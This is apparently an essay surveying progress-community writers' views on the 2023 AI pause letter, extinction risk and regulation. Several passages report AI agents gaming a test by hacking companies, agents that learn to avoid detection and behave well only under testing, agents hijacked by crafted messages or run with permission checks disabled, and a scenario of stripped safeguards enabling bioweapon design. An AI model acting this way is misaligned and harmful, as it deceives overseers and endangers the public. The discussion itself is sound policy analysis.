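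Ronald Bailey of the libertarian magazine Reason objected to the letter's demand that developers be confident of good effects before they build. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, he wrote that this would require nearly perfect foresight, which people do not have. He cited pessimists' failed predictions that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s and that oil production would peak in 2006, and optimists' failed prediction of colonies on the Moon. Bailey thought people advance by trial and error, and he approved of OpenAI's plan to release weaker models first and learn from them.

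Failed predictions of doom are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. Bailey quoted OpenAI's statement on planning for AGI for its passage about learning from weaker releases, and the institute quoted it for one about independent review before future training runs. Companies could have kept learning from GPT-4 during a pause, because it would have stayed in use. Bailey's argument is stronger against the letter's permanent standard of proof than against a six-month pause on training larger models.

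*Stop the AI Pause* (2023), a post published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has a similar problem in that it describes the letter as a call to freeze "deployment and research". The letter's request was much narrower. Hanson made much the same mistake when he called the proposal a moratorium on "AI research progress". The post's three authors had just served on an AI commission for the US Chamber of Commerce, where they heard about systems that detect strokes and cancers early. They warned that a pause could delay such advances, but work on most medical software could have continued.

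The AEI post is stronger on law. It points out that civil rights law, consumer protection and product recalls already apply to AI, and that courts can develop new remedies as actual problems arise. This is a reasonable way to handle a biased lending program or a faulty medical device, because victims can complain and regulators can correct the fault. But like Hanson's liability rules, it would do little to prevent a first mistake that kills everyone. The post also notes that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme. That is a closer precedent for cheating on an AI agreement than the diplomatic failures Cowen listed.

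### Marc Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist at the edge of the progress community, published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He was responding to the general fear of AI and the regulation he expected that fear to produce. He promised every child an "infinitely patient" AI tutor and called the spread of AI a moral obligation. He considered the alarm a moral panic like the ones over electric lighting, cars and radio, though he allowed that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern.

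Andreessen borrowed an idea from economics to explain how such a panic turns into law. During American Prohibition in the 1920s, Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists are people who truly believe AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and he cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which politicians promoted as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail" and which, he said, left those banks much larger.

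This theory is a useful warning about policy, because the company leaders who signed the extinction statement might have encouraged rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It explains the pause letter less well. Altman, whose company had the most advanced model, did not sign it, and a freeze on training would have restricted his next product more than any start-up's. The theory also cannot establish whether the danger is real, and Andreessen himself wrote that bootleggers can exploit Baptists who are right.

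Opponents of regulation can have mixed motives too. Smith's *Roundup #88* (2026) listed five groups that were resisting a slowdown in AI that September: libertarians and techno-optimists who object on principle, investors who fear for their profits, the Trump administration, China hawks, and progressives who had insisted that AI does not work. The first two groups fit Andreessen's pattern, but on the side opposing regulation. Andreessen belongs to both, as a techno-optimist who invests in technology companies.

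Andreessen called the claim that AI will kill everyone a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. He said it will no more come to life than a toaster will. The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, called this a bait and switch, because Andreessen credits AI with infinite patience and compassion when he describes its benefits, then reduces it to code when someone mentions harm.

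Andreessen's reply also fails because a program can do damage while carrying out a task, whether or not it wants anything in the way an animal does. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents tried to cheat on a test by hacking several companies. Smith (2026) suggested in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that this incident might be one reason for the public's growing alarm. A person can also give a program a destructive goal.

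Andreessen made a stronger point when he asked what would falsify the believers' hypothesis, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The institute had not said how labs would recognise a system safe enough to train. He also suggested that some believers wanted credit for important work, that others were paid to worry, and that the movement resembled a Californian cult, but none of this helps to decide whether the believers are right.

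### Noah Smith's argument in 2023

Smith had already made a more careful case against the fear of AI in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). Readers were commenting on it by 8 March 2023, so it was not a response to the letter or the statement. It was about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

Smith distinguished LLMs from AGI, which he agreed "might indeed kill us all" if anyone ever built it. He thought chatbots misled people because people judge one another's intelligence by conversation, and usually assume that someone who talks well can also reason about the physical world and pursue long-term interests. He compared an LLM to a fake hand at the end of a sleeve, which makes people assume there is an arm. He said LLMs could not do physics or play Go, and ran only when a person asked them for text.

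He then listed the ways humanity could die out fairly quickly: nuclear war, biological weapons, other catastrophic weapons, mass suicide, extermination by robots and environmental disaster. For each, he looked for a way an LLM could cause it. He thought nobody sensible would connect nuclear missiles to a chatbot's answers, and he did not think robots could act on text. He thought an LLM might teach terrorists to make weapons, but only with methods from books, papers or the web, which a determined person could find anyway.

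The remaining possibility was that an LLM might talk people into destroying themselves. Smith replied that cults and despots already do that, so he wanted weapons systems that could withstand human madness whether or not AI slowed down. He also expected people to notice a malicious LLM before then, since it would probably persuade people to do lesser harms first. He concluded that LLMs only talk, "and they only do it when you tell them to."

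Several readers objected that Smith was attacking a straw man, because people who worried about AI feared what LLMs might lead to, not the current chatbots. In the comments on Noahpinion, he answered that LLMs were "qualitatively different from AGI", so it was a mistake to think of them as a step toward it. Much of his essay's reassurance depended on that answer, because without it he had shown only that the systems of early 2023 were harmless, which few of his opponents denied.

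### What changed Smith's mind

As late as December 2025, Smith (2025) wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he was not very afraid of superintelligence, and that a species too frightened to invent anything new would lead a poor and boring existence. His essay of 13 February 2026, *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026), was gloomier. AI was winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and taking over much of software engineering, and he compared living with it to sleeping beside a tiger for the rest of one's life.

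Readers asked what had changed his mind. A few days later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he attributed some of the gloom to his pet rabbit being sick. He had always expected something to supersede humanity eventually, but he had become much more worried about a catastrophe that would kill people. He said he had been wrong in his 2023 essay to assume that LLMs could only talk. Computer code is also a language, and in some respects an easier one to learn, because running a program shows whether it works. Once LLMs could write code and act on it as agents, repeating steps until a task was finished, they could do a great deal without persuading anyone.

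One danger Smith had missed was starvation. Software runs nearly all farm machinery in rich countries, and AI will soon write most of that software. If it failed, or an AI sabotaged it, too few human programmers might remain to repair it. Smith cited a randomised trial by Anthropic in which developers who used AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about the code they had just written. He did not put this danger first, because many companies make AI and people could probably use one system to repair what another had broken.

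He most feared engineered viruses. He imagined a terrorist who strips the safeguards from a nearly state-of-the-art AI, has it design a hundred viruses with a 90% death rate and a long period without symptoms, and then has it hack automated laboratories to produce them. He cited a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories that researchers at the Center for AI Safety had helped create. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. This result also undermines his 2023 comparison of LLMs to search engines, because a model that can work out why an experiment failed offers a would-be attacker much more than a faster search of the literature.

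Hanson relied on punishment and the fear of retaliation to keep order. Smith later described a difficult case for that approach, an angry teenager who wants the whole human race to die, himself included. The threat of a lawsuit or prison would not deter him.

In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he now put the combined risk of extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10%, and that he expected some people to survive. He had earlier put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of collapse at perhaps 1%. He reached the new, rough figure partly by pressing several AI models, which started at about 1.5%, to consider more dangers, and partly from a survey in which many forecasters clustered near zero or 10%. He expects AI to become a "genie", powerful and obedient to whoever commands it, before it becomes a "god" with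 stable purposes of its own, and he considers the genie more dangerous.

He therefore still rejects much of what Yudkowsky fears. He wrote in Noahpinion that an army of robots is a distant prospect because robotics is rudimentary and, for years, AI will need people to act for it in the physical world. He also expects a true superintelligence to see that peaceful coexistence is better for it than genocide, reasoning that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This is weak support for so much confidence, because humans share needs and feelings that an AI may lack, and peaceful societies have still driven many less intelligent species to extinction.

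By the autumn, Smith wanted both sceptics and China to be "properly scared" of AI, but he doubted that the debate over slowing it down was about the right danger. On 20 November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reviewed the evidence on whether AI would soon improve itself at runaway speed, though he had become increasingly sceptical that this was the right question to discuss. Hanson had given a similar scenario a probability below 1%. The research group METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each gain took more resources than the last, which makes an explosion less likely.

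Smith called AI biosecurity the most pressing issue facing humanity in his 4 December introduction to *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), a conversation with the writer Ramez Naam. This fear only partly supports a pause. Stopping new training runs could keep future models from making an attack easier, but it would not affect the models that terrorists can already use. Keeping people in charge of virology laboratories would help more directly, though Smith doubts that laboratories competing to work faster will all do it.

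## Writers who accepted the risk but not a pause

Jason Crawford never relied on the idea that language models only talk, which Noah Smith took almost three years to give up. On 28 March 2023, three weeks after Smith's reassuring essay and a day before the pause letter became public, Crawford wrote that chatbots and image generators did not yet pursue goals of their own, but that people would "inevitably" build and deploy systems that did.

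Crawford made this prediction in *Four lenses on AI risks*, a short post on his blog, The Roots of Progress. He did not mention the letter, which was still under embargo. The post therefore shows what a core member of the progress community thought about the danger before the public argument over a pause began.

### Crawford's four comparisons

Each of Crawford's lenses compares AI to something familiar. He began with ordinary software, which always has bugs, and has more of them when it is complex and its makers understand it poorly. Engineers train an AI model instead of designing it piece by piece, so they understand it very poorly. Testing will catch some bugs, but others will appear only when the system is in use, perhaps running a factory or a power plant. He also compared AI to complex systems such as finance, which can look stable and then collapse with little warning.

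An AI could fail in these ways without having any goals. Crawford next compared AI to an agent, in the economist's sense of someone who acts on another person's behalf but has interests of their own. A demagogue claims to represent the people while seeking power and riches, and an employee can chase a bonus in ways that hurt the company. Rules only partly prevent this, because some agents learn to follow them and others learn "don't get caught". Societies respond with laws, reputations and limits on power. Crawford concluded that, at a minimum, people should not give AI "any more power or freedom, with any less scrutiny" than they would give a human.

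He also posted the piece to LessWrong, as jasoncrawford, and a reader there asked how that rule followed from the existence of laws and reputations. The question is fair, because those checks work among people of roughly equal strength, and nobody knows how well they would work on something much more capable. But Crawford offered the rule only as a minimum.

Even minimal precautions have proved hard to keep. The investor Nat Friedman, who now works at Meta, described his own AI agent on stage in spring 2026, in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. He had told it to do whatever it took to make sure he drank enough water. It sent him to the kitchen, used the cameras in his house to watch him drink a bottle, and sent him a picture of himself doing it. Friedman enjoyed this, but he called such agents "quite unsafe" because a stranger can take one over with a well-crafted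 message, and he keeps his away from his email. He also said that everyone he knew ran their coding agents with the permission checks switched off.

In his last and most alarming comparison, Crawford suggested that an AI might be like a far more advanced culture, such as the Western empires that overran other societies, or a more intelligent species, as humans were when they came to dominate the Earth. People might live like well-kept pets at best, while at worst the AI might exploit them like livestock, exterminate them like pests or drive them extinct through neglect. Crawford called this an extreme version of the problem with agents, in which the agent is far more powerful than the person it works for. He thought how much people worried about extinction probably depended on whether they found such stories far-fetched or obvious, but he did not say which view he held.

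The day before, Cowen had compared AI to the printing press and fire, which are both tools. Two of Crawford's four comparisons are to things with interests of their own, so his post is much closer to Mowshowitz's view of the danger than to Cowen's. None of the four covers deliberate misuse, and another LessWrong reader suggested adding AI as a tool in the hands of someone malicious, the danger Smith later came to fear most.

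"I don't yet have solutions for any of these", Crawford wrote at the end. He hoped the comparisons would help people locate their disagreements and learn from the past.

### Testing without permission

In July 2023, Crawford appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He and the host discussed the four lenses, whether to slow down specific technologies, and "solutionism", his name for taking problems seriously and expecting to solve them. They also covered insurance and bug bounties, neither of which requires an official to approve a product. Insurers charge more to cover riskier products, and bug bounties pay outsiders who find flaws.

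Crawford set out a fuller policy in June 2024, in a published exchange with Clara Collier. He wanted developers to test models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards, and adopt responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. He also wanted the world to strengthen its defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI caused them.

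He opposed new government agencies to regulate AI, especially any whose approval a system would need before release, and most of all any that believed systems had to be "proven safe". He also opposed licences for AI chips, for large clusters of them, and for training runs. He thought enforcing such licences worldwide would require draconian tracking and "a frightening expansion of government surveillance".

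Crawford therefore accepted the danger but rejected most of the measures that the pause letter had asked for. He did not discuss the letter itself. He complained that vague plans to steer technology turn into "generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress in a field", and he thought this was happening with AI.

Crawford agreed that differential technological development, in which society speeds up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones, was possible and desirable. But he complained that he heard far more people recommend it in the abstract than work out which technologies to favour in a particular field.

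Collier replied that the idea is at least as much about what to build as about what to hold back. She cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose projects include security protocols for machines that make DNA, stations that detect viruses in wastewater, and ultraviolet light that kills germs. Very little of this work is regulation. She saw similar projects in AI, such as better safety tests and methods for getting useful work out of a potentially dangerous model. Crawford was grateful for such projects, and by this point the two agreed on most of what engineers should do.

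They disagreed more about government regulation. Collier was not committed for or against any particular measure, but she thought a competent and knowledgeable agency could be good for an industry, and gave aviation as her example. The example was well chosen, because aviation authorities certify an aircraft design before it can carry passengers, and Crawford least wanted an AI agency to have that power. He did not respond to the example. In his next letter, he complained instead that the regulators of nuclear power and medicine approved too little.

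Collier nearly agreed with him about nuclear power. She called the overregulation of American reactors a terrible mistake, and traced it partly to reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and fallout. She wrote that when people raise the alarm about a real risk, "it's hard to control the magnitude of the response", and that she could easily imagine the AI safety movement making the same mistake.

Crawford's own model was Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical components, firefighting equipment and building materials in the late nineteenth century. He credited its standards with a dramatic fall in the number of fires, and hoped that the non-profit METR would do the same for AI. But Underwriters Laboratories grew out of the fire insurance business, and insurers had good reason to insist on its label because fires cost them money. METR, which began as the team that tested an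 early version of GPT-4, had neither insurers nor a law behind it, so it depended on what AI companies chose to show it.

Some of that pressure may now come from customers. At the Stripe event, the investor Daniel Gross, who also works at Meta, said that worries about safety had begun to limit how fast businesses adopted AI in early 2026. That supports Crawford's hope that AI can become safer without an approval agency. But businesses mostly worry about harm to themselves, and they have no say over a model that its developer uses only internally.

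Testing also fits some of Crawford's comparisons better than others. It is a sensible way to find bugs but much less reliable against an agent that has learned not to get caught, because such an agent would behave well during the test. Crawford described this problem in 2023, but nothing in his 2024 list deals with it directly.

### Slowing AI by raising the standard

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, had fewer doubts about government intervention. He had helped to popularise supply-side progressivism, the left-leaning strand of the progress community, but his main platform was outside that community and he is best counted as a peripheral ally. His position was the closest to the pause letter's of any writer in this middle group.

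Klein had reached his view before the letter appeared. In *This Changes Everything*, a column of 12 March (Klein, 2023), he described a race in which a company or country that slows down expects the others to push harder. He thought this fatalism became an excuse for going faster. According to the excerpt in MindBlog (2023), he believed that either humanity had to adapt much more quickly or "a collective, enforceable decision must be made to slow the development" of AI. He quoted the AI safety researcher Katja Grace, who joked that people were arrogant enough to think they might build a god-machine but not deluded enough to think they could coordinate. Two weeks later, Cowen cited the same race to argue that Americans had no real choice.

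A week after the column, Klein warned in the description of his podcast episode *My View on A.I.* that change might soon become "far faster than is safe for society". But in *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy*, published on 7 April after the letter came out, Klein (2023) reported "mixed feelings" about the calls for a pause. He worried less about rogue AI than about the incentives of the companies and countries building it, and he wanted a public vision of what AI should be for.

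That summer, Klein explained how he would slow AI down in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. He thought people could win a political fight by demanding better products, but not by saying "We need to pause because we think you're going to kill everybody". Congress might, for example, bar companies from releasing certain systems until they could explain how those systems reached their answers. No company knew how to do that, so the rule would have made the leading systems illegal for the time being. Klein recognised that the demand might be impossible to meet, but he still wanted explainable systems.

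Klein's rule could have been much harsher in practice than a six-month pause in training, because it would have applied to products already on sale and lasted until researchers solved an open scientific problem. It is also close to the "proven safe" standard that Crawford feared. Klein cited nuclear power as a precedent for slowing things down in this way, since a company in the United States can hardly build a nuclear plant at all, but most of the progress community sees that example as a warning.

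Klein's proposal on liability was milder. American law largely shields social media companies from responsibility for what their users post, and he did not want AI companies to have the same protection. He said that a microwave oven's manufacturer is not to blame if someone hits a person with the oven, but is to blame if the oven explodes because it was badly made. Likewise, a model's developer should be responsible for harms it could reasonably have predicted or tested for. A company that expected a court to read its internal emails would test more carefully before release. Hanson also wanted to rely on liability, but as an alternative to slowing down, whereas Klein hoped it would slow companies down for a good reason.

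Klein was more sceptical than Crawford about outside testing. He had talked to some of the auditors and was far from convinced that anyone understood the models well enough to audit them. He feared "audit-washing", in which people trust a model more than they should because it passed an audit. A system that kept learning after release could also change after the audit. He thought auditing made a lot of sense if progress was gradual, but that there might be few good policies of any kind if it was exponential, because lawmakers always lag behind.

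He expected Congress to act only after something went wrong, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous scam. He advised people worried about AI to prepare detailed proposals before then and get to know the officials who would need them. Only seven people may read a think tank's report, he said, but five of them may be congressional staff working on the issue.

Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring and co-founded the news site Vox with Klein, also took the danger seriously early on. A year before the letter, Yglesias (2022) argued in the Slow Boring post *The case for Terminator analogies* that Skynet, the military computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was a decent introduction to AI risk. He wrote that the films covered the issue less well than Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but that most people would never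 read the book and he had only skimmed it himself.

On 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter's release, Yglesias (2023) answered readers' questions about AI in *Pre-election mailbag* without mentioning the letter. One reader asked why so many people still dismissed chatbots as fancy autocomplete. Yglesias thought those people misunderstood the human mind, since human thought could be described as mere mechanism just as a chatbot's conversation could. He had recently enjoyed arguing about neoliberalism with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Although he found chatbots impressive, he did not find them useful for his own work.

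In August 2024, Yglesias (2024) objected in *What the AI debate is really about* to dividing people into "doomers" and optimists. He wrote that an unregulated electricity market would cause unacceptable pollution and death, yet nobody calls people who want to regulate utilities "electricity doomers". The comparison makes a good case for permanent rules but no case for a pause, because power stations keep running while they are regulated. In a Slow Boring podcast about AI and jobs, he again denied being a doomer. He said he was extremely optimistic that technology could make human toil unnecessary, and wanted people to take that prospect seriously so that the benefits would be widely shared.

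### Michael Nielsen and recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen had more personal reasons to resist the case for slowing down, because he had spent much of his career trying to speed up science. In 2018 he and Patrick Collison wrote an article for *The Atlantic* about how much less discovery each dollar of research seemed to produce than it once had. In 2023 he set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about existential risk from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, but it took him months. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), published that September, is written as an imaginary interview because he thought an ordinary essay would imply too much confidence.

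Nielsen believed the risk was serious, but he refused to give a "probability of doom". Crawford distrusted such numbers when uncertainty is deep, while Nielsen's reason was that the outcome depends on what people choose to do. He had become frustrated with hearing people at AI companies quote their odds as if they could not change them.

To explain his fear, Nielsen asked readers to set AI aside and imagine an oracle that knows everything. Someone asks it for a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month destroy the world without arousing suspicion. Nielsen called these "recipes for ruin" and found that people's intuitions about whether they exist differed enormously. His favourite example was ice-nine, a form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that is solid at room temperature and freezes any ordinary water it touches. A tiny crystal, which would take very little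 energy to make, would freeze all the oceans.

Nielsen argued that the absence of ice-nine in nature shows only that it is unlikely to form by accident, and is little evidence about whether someone could design it. He was answering people who say that if ice-nine were possible, it would have formed by chance long ago. Evolution has also produced something comparable. About 2.4 billion years ago, certain bacteria developed a new kind of photosynthesis and filled the air with oxygen, which probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth.

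Nielsen then described four ways ruin might be avoided, and he doubted all of them. Recipes for ruin might not exist. If they do, a superintelligence might not be able to find them. If it can, its safeguards might keep people from getting them. If the safeguards fail, there might be nobody both willing and able to use one.

His argument supports more hope than he expressed, because any one of those conditions would be enough to prevent disaster. If each had an even and independent chance of failing, the risk of disaster would be one in sixteen. That is still a dreadful risk of the world ending, and the last condition deserves worse than even odds. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, pointed out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had already tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone.

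In the same essay, he suggested that many economists find existential risk unconvincing because they have less feel than physicists and chemists for how much potential is hidden in the physical world. A few decades before Hiroshima, almost nobody suspected that bringing together two inert pieces of metal could destroy a city. This may explain some of the disagreement within the progress community, but it doesn't fit Robin Hanson, who has a master's degree in physics and was among the least worried people in the debate.

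Nielsen's argument is also a problem for anyone who, like Cowen, wanted both rapid progress and more work on alignment. Nielsen argued that alignment had sped AI up by making it attractive to customers, investors and governments. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to produce offensive messages in 2016, he wrote, AI would still be a minor story on an inside page. He compared alignment to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

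The safeguards are also easy to remove. People have altered the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce material its makers had tried to prevent. Even if one company built a perfectly safe superintelligence, others could use its ideas to build less safe ones as costs fell, so alignment would have to succeed for every such system, forever. Nielsen thought this seemed to require all-seeing surveillance, which he called "a fraught path". He wondered whether people could instead watch one another, as well as governments and companies.

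Crawford had ruled out much of that surveillance, and his tests would apply to one product at a time. If Nielsen is right, careful testing by the leading companies would not be enough, because the danger could come from a careless or malicious group that never had its system tested. A six-month pause would not be enough either. His argument implies a need for either lasting control over the technology or much better defences against the harm people could do with it.

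Nielsen did not take a side on whether to slow AI down. He warned that doing so could greatly harm humanity if people like him are wrong to worry, and he admitted his frustration at "still not knowing what to do". In his 2024 essay he described a personal crisis over the question. He had thought about changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist or taking down his online textbook about neural networks, but decided that these would be reflexive rather than considered responses.

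Nielsen's main fear has stayed much the same. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that people who find a rogue AI implausible have been wrong to dismiss existential risk altogether, because the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give. Smith reached a similar conclusion in 2026, using the example of an obedient "genie". By then Nielsen had been writing about existential risk for two and a half years, up to his February 2026 essay "Which Future?"

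### Patrick Collison

Patrick Collison, who co-wrote the essay that gave the progress community its name, was among the people Nielsen thanked for conversations that informed his 2023 notes. In interviews, Collison took the danger seriously but did not take a side, and he thought the future was unusually hard to predict.

In *Patrick Collison (Stripe CEO)*, an interview from early 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Collison how he was thinking about AI. Collison replied that everyone had to be "highly perplexed", because a sensible verdict would have changed so often over the previous eight years. He said the big question was how far the scaling laws would hold, meaning the regular patterns by which models improve with more data and computing power. He said people's feelings about AI ought to depend heavily on the exact shape of those curves, which he did not think anyone knew.

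Collison was more specific about biology. Patel asked whether discoveries at the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation Collison had co-founded, might help people do harm. Collison thought a group of very capable people could already cause a terrible epidemic with known techniques, so new knowledge was not the main constraint. But he knew of no law of physics that ruled out a language model able to help anybody make and spread smallpox. As for whether the world would be fine if such a model were widely available, he said, "Maybe, but maybe not."

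He proposed more biological research. People need better tools against existing diseases, and he thought developing them would probably be close to the best preparation for an attack. This is a reasonable case for research, and Crawford's call for stronger pandemic defences rests on a similar idea. But it doesn't fully address the smallpox example, because a developer can release a model in a day and cannot recall downloaded copies, while a new vaccine or treatment takes much longer to reach everyone.

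Patel then suggested that Collison might one day run an emergency effort on AI like Fast Grants, which Collison, Cowen and others had set up to fund Covid research quickly. Collison called Fast Grants "three beloved squirrels in a trench coat" and recommended finding a real expert, as the American government did when it chose Moncef Slaoui to lead its Covid vaccine programme. But Slaoui had promising vaccines to buy, and nobody in 2024 had anything equivalent for an AI that its developers could not control. Collison also expected the ability to adapt to become much more valuable over the next decade.

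These answers don't show whether Collison favoured a pause. He didn't mention the letter in them, and even a missing signature would prove little, since Yudkowsky supported a pause but refused to sign.

By 2026 Collison no longer seemed to doubt that progress would be fast. When he interviewed Friedman and Gross at the Stripe event, he said it was day 120 of the "singularity", the point when AI starts changing the world faster than anyone can foresee. He was partly joking, but he wanted to know how strange things would get. Friedman expected years of shock and some periods of chaos. He also thought progress would get faster, because people still had to run the experiments that improve the models, and every AI laboratory was trying to automate that work. When Gross said he could not tell whether AI would push prices up or down, Collison agreed that nobody knew even the direction of its effects.

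## Funders and economists who signed

The extinction statement's signers with ties to the progress community were mostly people who funded its work or did research that it draws on. The several hundred names that the Center for AI Safety displays first under the statement do not include Patrick Collison, Cowen, Crawford, Noah Smith or Alex Tabarrok, the economist who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen.

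### Names on the lists

The signatory Samuel R. Bowman is an AI researcher at New York University and Anthropic, not the Sam Bowman who edits *Works in Progress*. The signatory closest to being a progress writer is probably Kanjun Qiu, who ran the AI company Generally Intelligent and wrote a long essay on metascience with Michael Nielsen in 2022.

The closest link between the list and the progress community is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It funded Crawford, as well as work on innovation policy and metascience. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplied most of its money, signed the statement. So did Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, and at least four of its staff: Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Luke Muehlhauser, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. All four worked on catastrophic risks, so their signatures are weak evidence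 of what their colleagues in innovation policy thought.

The main funders and economists on the list stood at different distances from the progress community:

| Signer | Position in 2023 | Tie to the progress community |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Chief executive, Asana | Affiliated, as Open Philanthropy's main donor |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-chief executive, Open Philanthropy | Affiliated, as a funder |
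| Erik Brynjolfsson | Professor, Stanford | Affiliated; studies digital technology and productivity |
| Anton Korinek | Professor of economics, University of Virginia | Loosely affiliated; studies the economics of advanced AI |
| Jason Abaluck | Professor of economics, Yale | Slight; mainly a health economist |
| Eva Vivalt | Economist at Toronto; director, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | Slight; her institute was closer to effective altruism |
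| Vitalik Buterin | Founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum | Ally at the edge; a techno-optimist who favours defensive technologies |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | Outside it; a funder of AI safety |

The list that the Center for AI Safety had online on 31 May, the day after the statement's release, already included everyone in the table except perhaps Buterin. His name now comes straight after Tallinn's, but it was not in that position on 31 May, so he probably signed later.

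Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also signed the pause letter. It is unclear whether Buterin did. e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) included a copy of the letter's list of signatories on 29 March, with Tallinn eighth. At least six of the first twelve people on that list went on to sign the extinction statement: Tallinn, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Emad Mostaque, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and Valerie Pisano, who runs the Canadian research institute Mila. Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari are not among the names the Center displays. But, as Meyer noticed, many of the leading figures behind the extinction statement had not signed the pause letter.

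Both lists consist of names and job titles, so the signers' reasons have to come from what they wrote or said elsewhere.

### Karnofsky's exception for AI

Karnofsky gave an unusually full account of his views in an October 2023 essay, writing for himself and not for Open Philanthropy. He began by disclosing that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei had signed the extinction statement too.

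He started from a view Crawford could have shared, writing that his strong default was to think scientific and technological progress was good and worries about it were overblown. He made exceptions for AI, because it might transform the world faster and more radically than anything before it, and for advances in biology that could help people make weapons.

Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies developed the technology fairly soon and on something like the current path. He also saw a serious chance, above 10%, that AI able to transform the world would arrive within a few years. He thought that would be too soon, because companies would need years to secure their models against theft, and nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed for alignment would come.

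A range from 10% to 90% is too wide to be much of a forecast, but his argument depends only on the low end. Few people would accept a one in ten chance of losing control of the world to get a technology sooner. But he didn't defend these figures at any length, so the essay gives someone like Hanson, who thought such disasters very unlikely, little reason to change his mind.

Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. Governments would stop companies from making general AI systems more capable, building more of the chips that large training runs need, or looking for more efficient training methods. The pause would end when developers could show how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and another might follow soon after. He thought this sequence could plausibly last for decades.

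He did not campaign for any of this, because he expected real governments to produce something much patchier. If only some countries paused, researchers would move to the others. If a law stopped large training runs but let chips and methods improve, progress after the restart might be faster, and the race fiercer, than if nobody had paused. If the rules relied on companies' honesty, only the cautious companies would drop out.

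Karnofsky said he would probably welcome an American law against training runs above the existing scale, provided it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put convincing limits on the danger. This held even if enforcement was weak at first and there was no international agreement, because the law would signal to other countries how serious the threat was. He would oppose a pause based on unevenly enforced executive orders that the next administration would probably cancel. He had little confidence in either judgement.

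Karnofsky shared Cowen's low expectations of government but drew a different conclusion from them. He had spent several months promoting responsible scaling policies, the advance commitments that Crawford also came to support. He liked them partly because people who thought the danger remote could accept a commitment to stop only under certain conditions. Companies could also test and correct the rules before legislatures made them law. But he did not think voluntary policies would be enough, and he wanted regulation that was almost certainly stricter than the companies' own rules. Crawford opposed most of the laws that could have imposed such regulation.

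Anthropic, his wife's company, had published a policy of this kind the month before, so Karnofsky was recommending what the company already did over a measure that would have halted much of its business. This is a good reason to read his case for the policies with some care, but less of a reason to doubt what he wrote about the danger, because the global pause he called ideal would have cost both companies, and his own household, a great deal.

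### Scott Aaronson's four questions

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is at most an ally of the progress community. When the pause letter came out, he was spending a year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety. Within days he explained in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* why he had not signed, and asked the signatories four questions.

He asked whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, radio, aeroplanes and the internet. He asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. Cowen and Mowshowitz were arguing about much the same questions that week.

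Aaronson's last question was for signers who had spent years mocking GPT models as unimpressive. He asked how they could now call the same models an existential danger. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he argued, then GPT-5 should be safer, and companies should build it as fast as they could. If it was dangerous because it was too smart, he wanted the signers to admit it.

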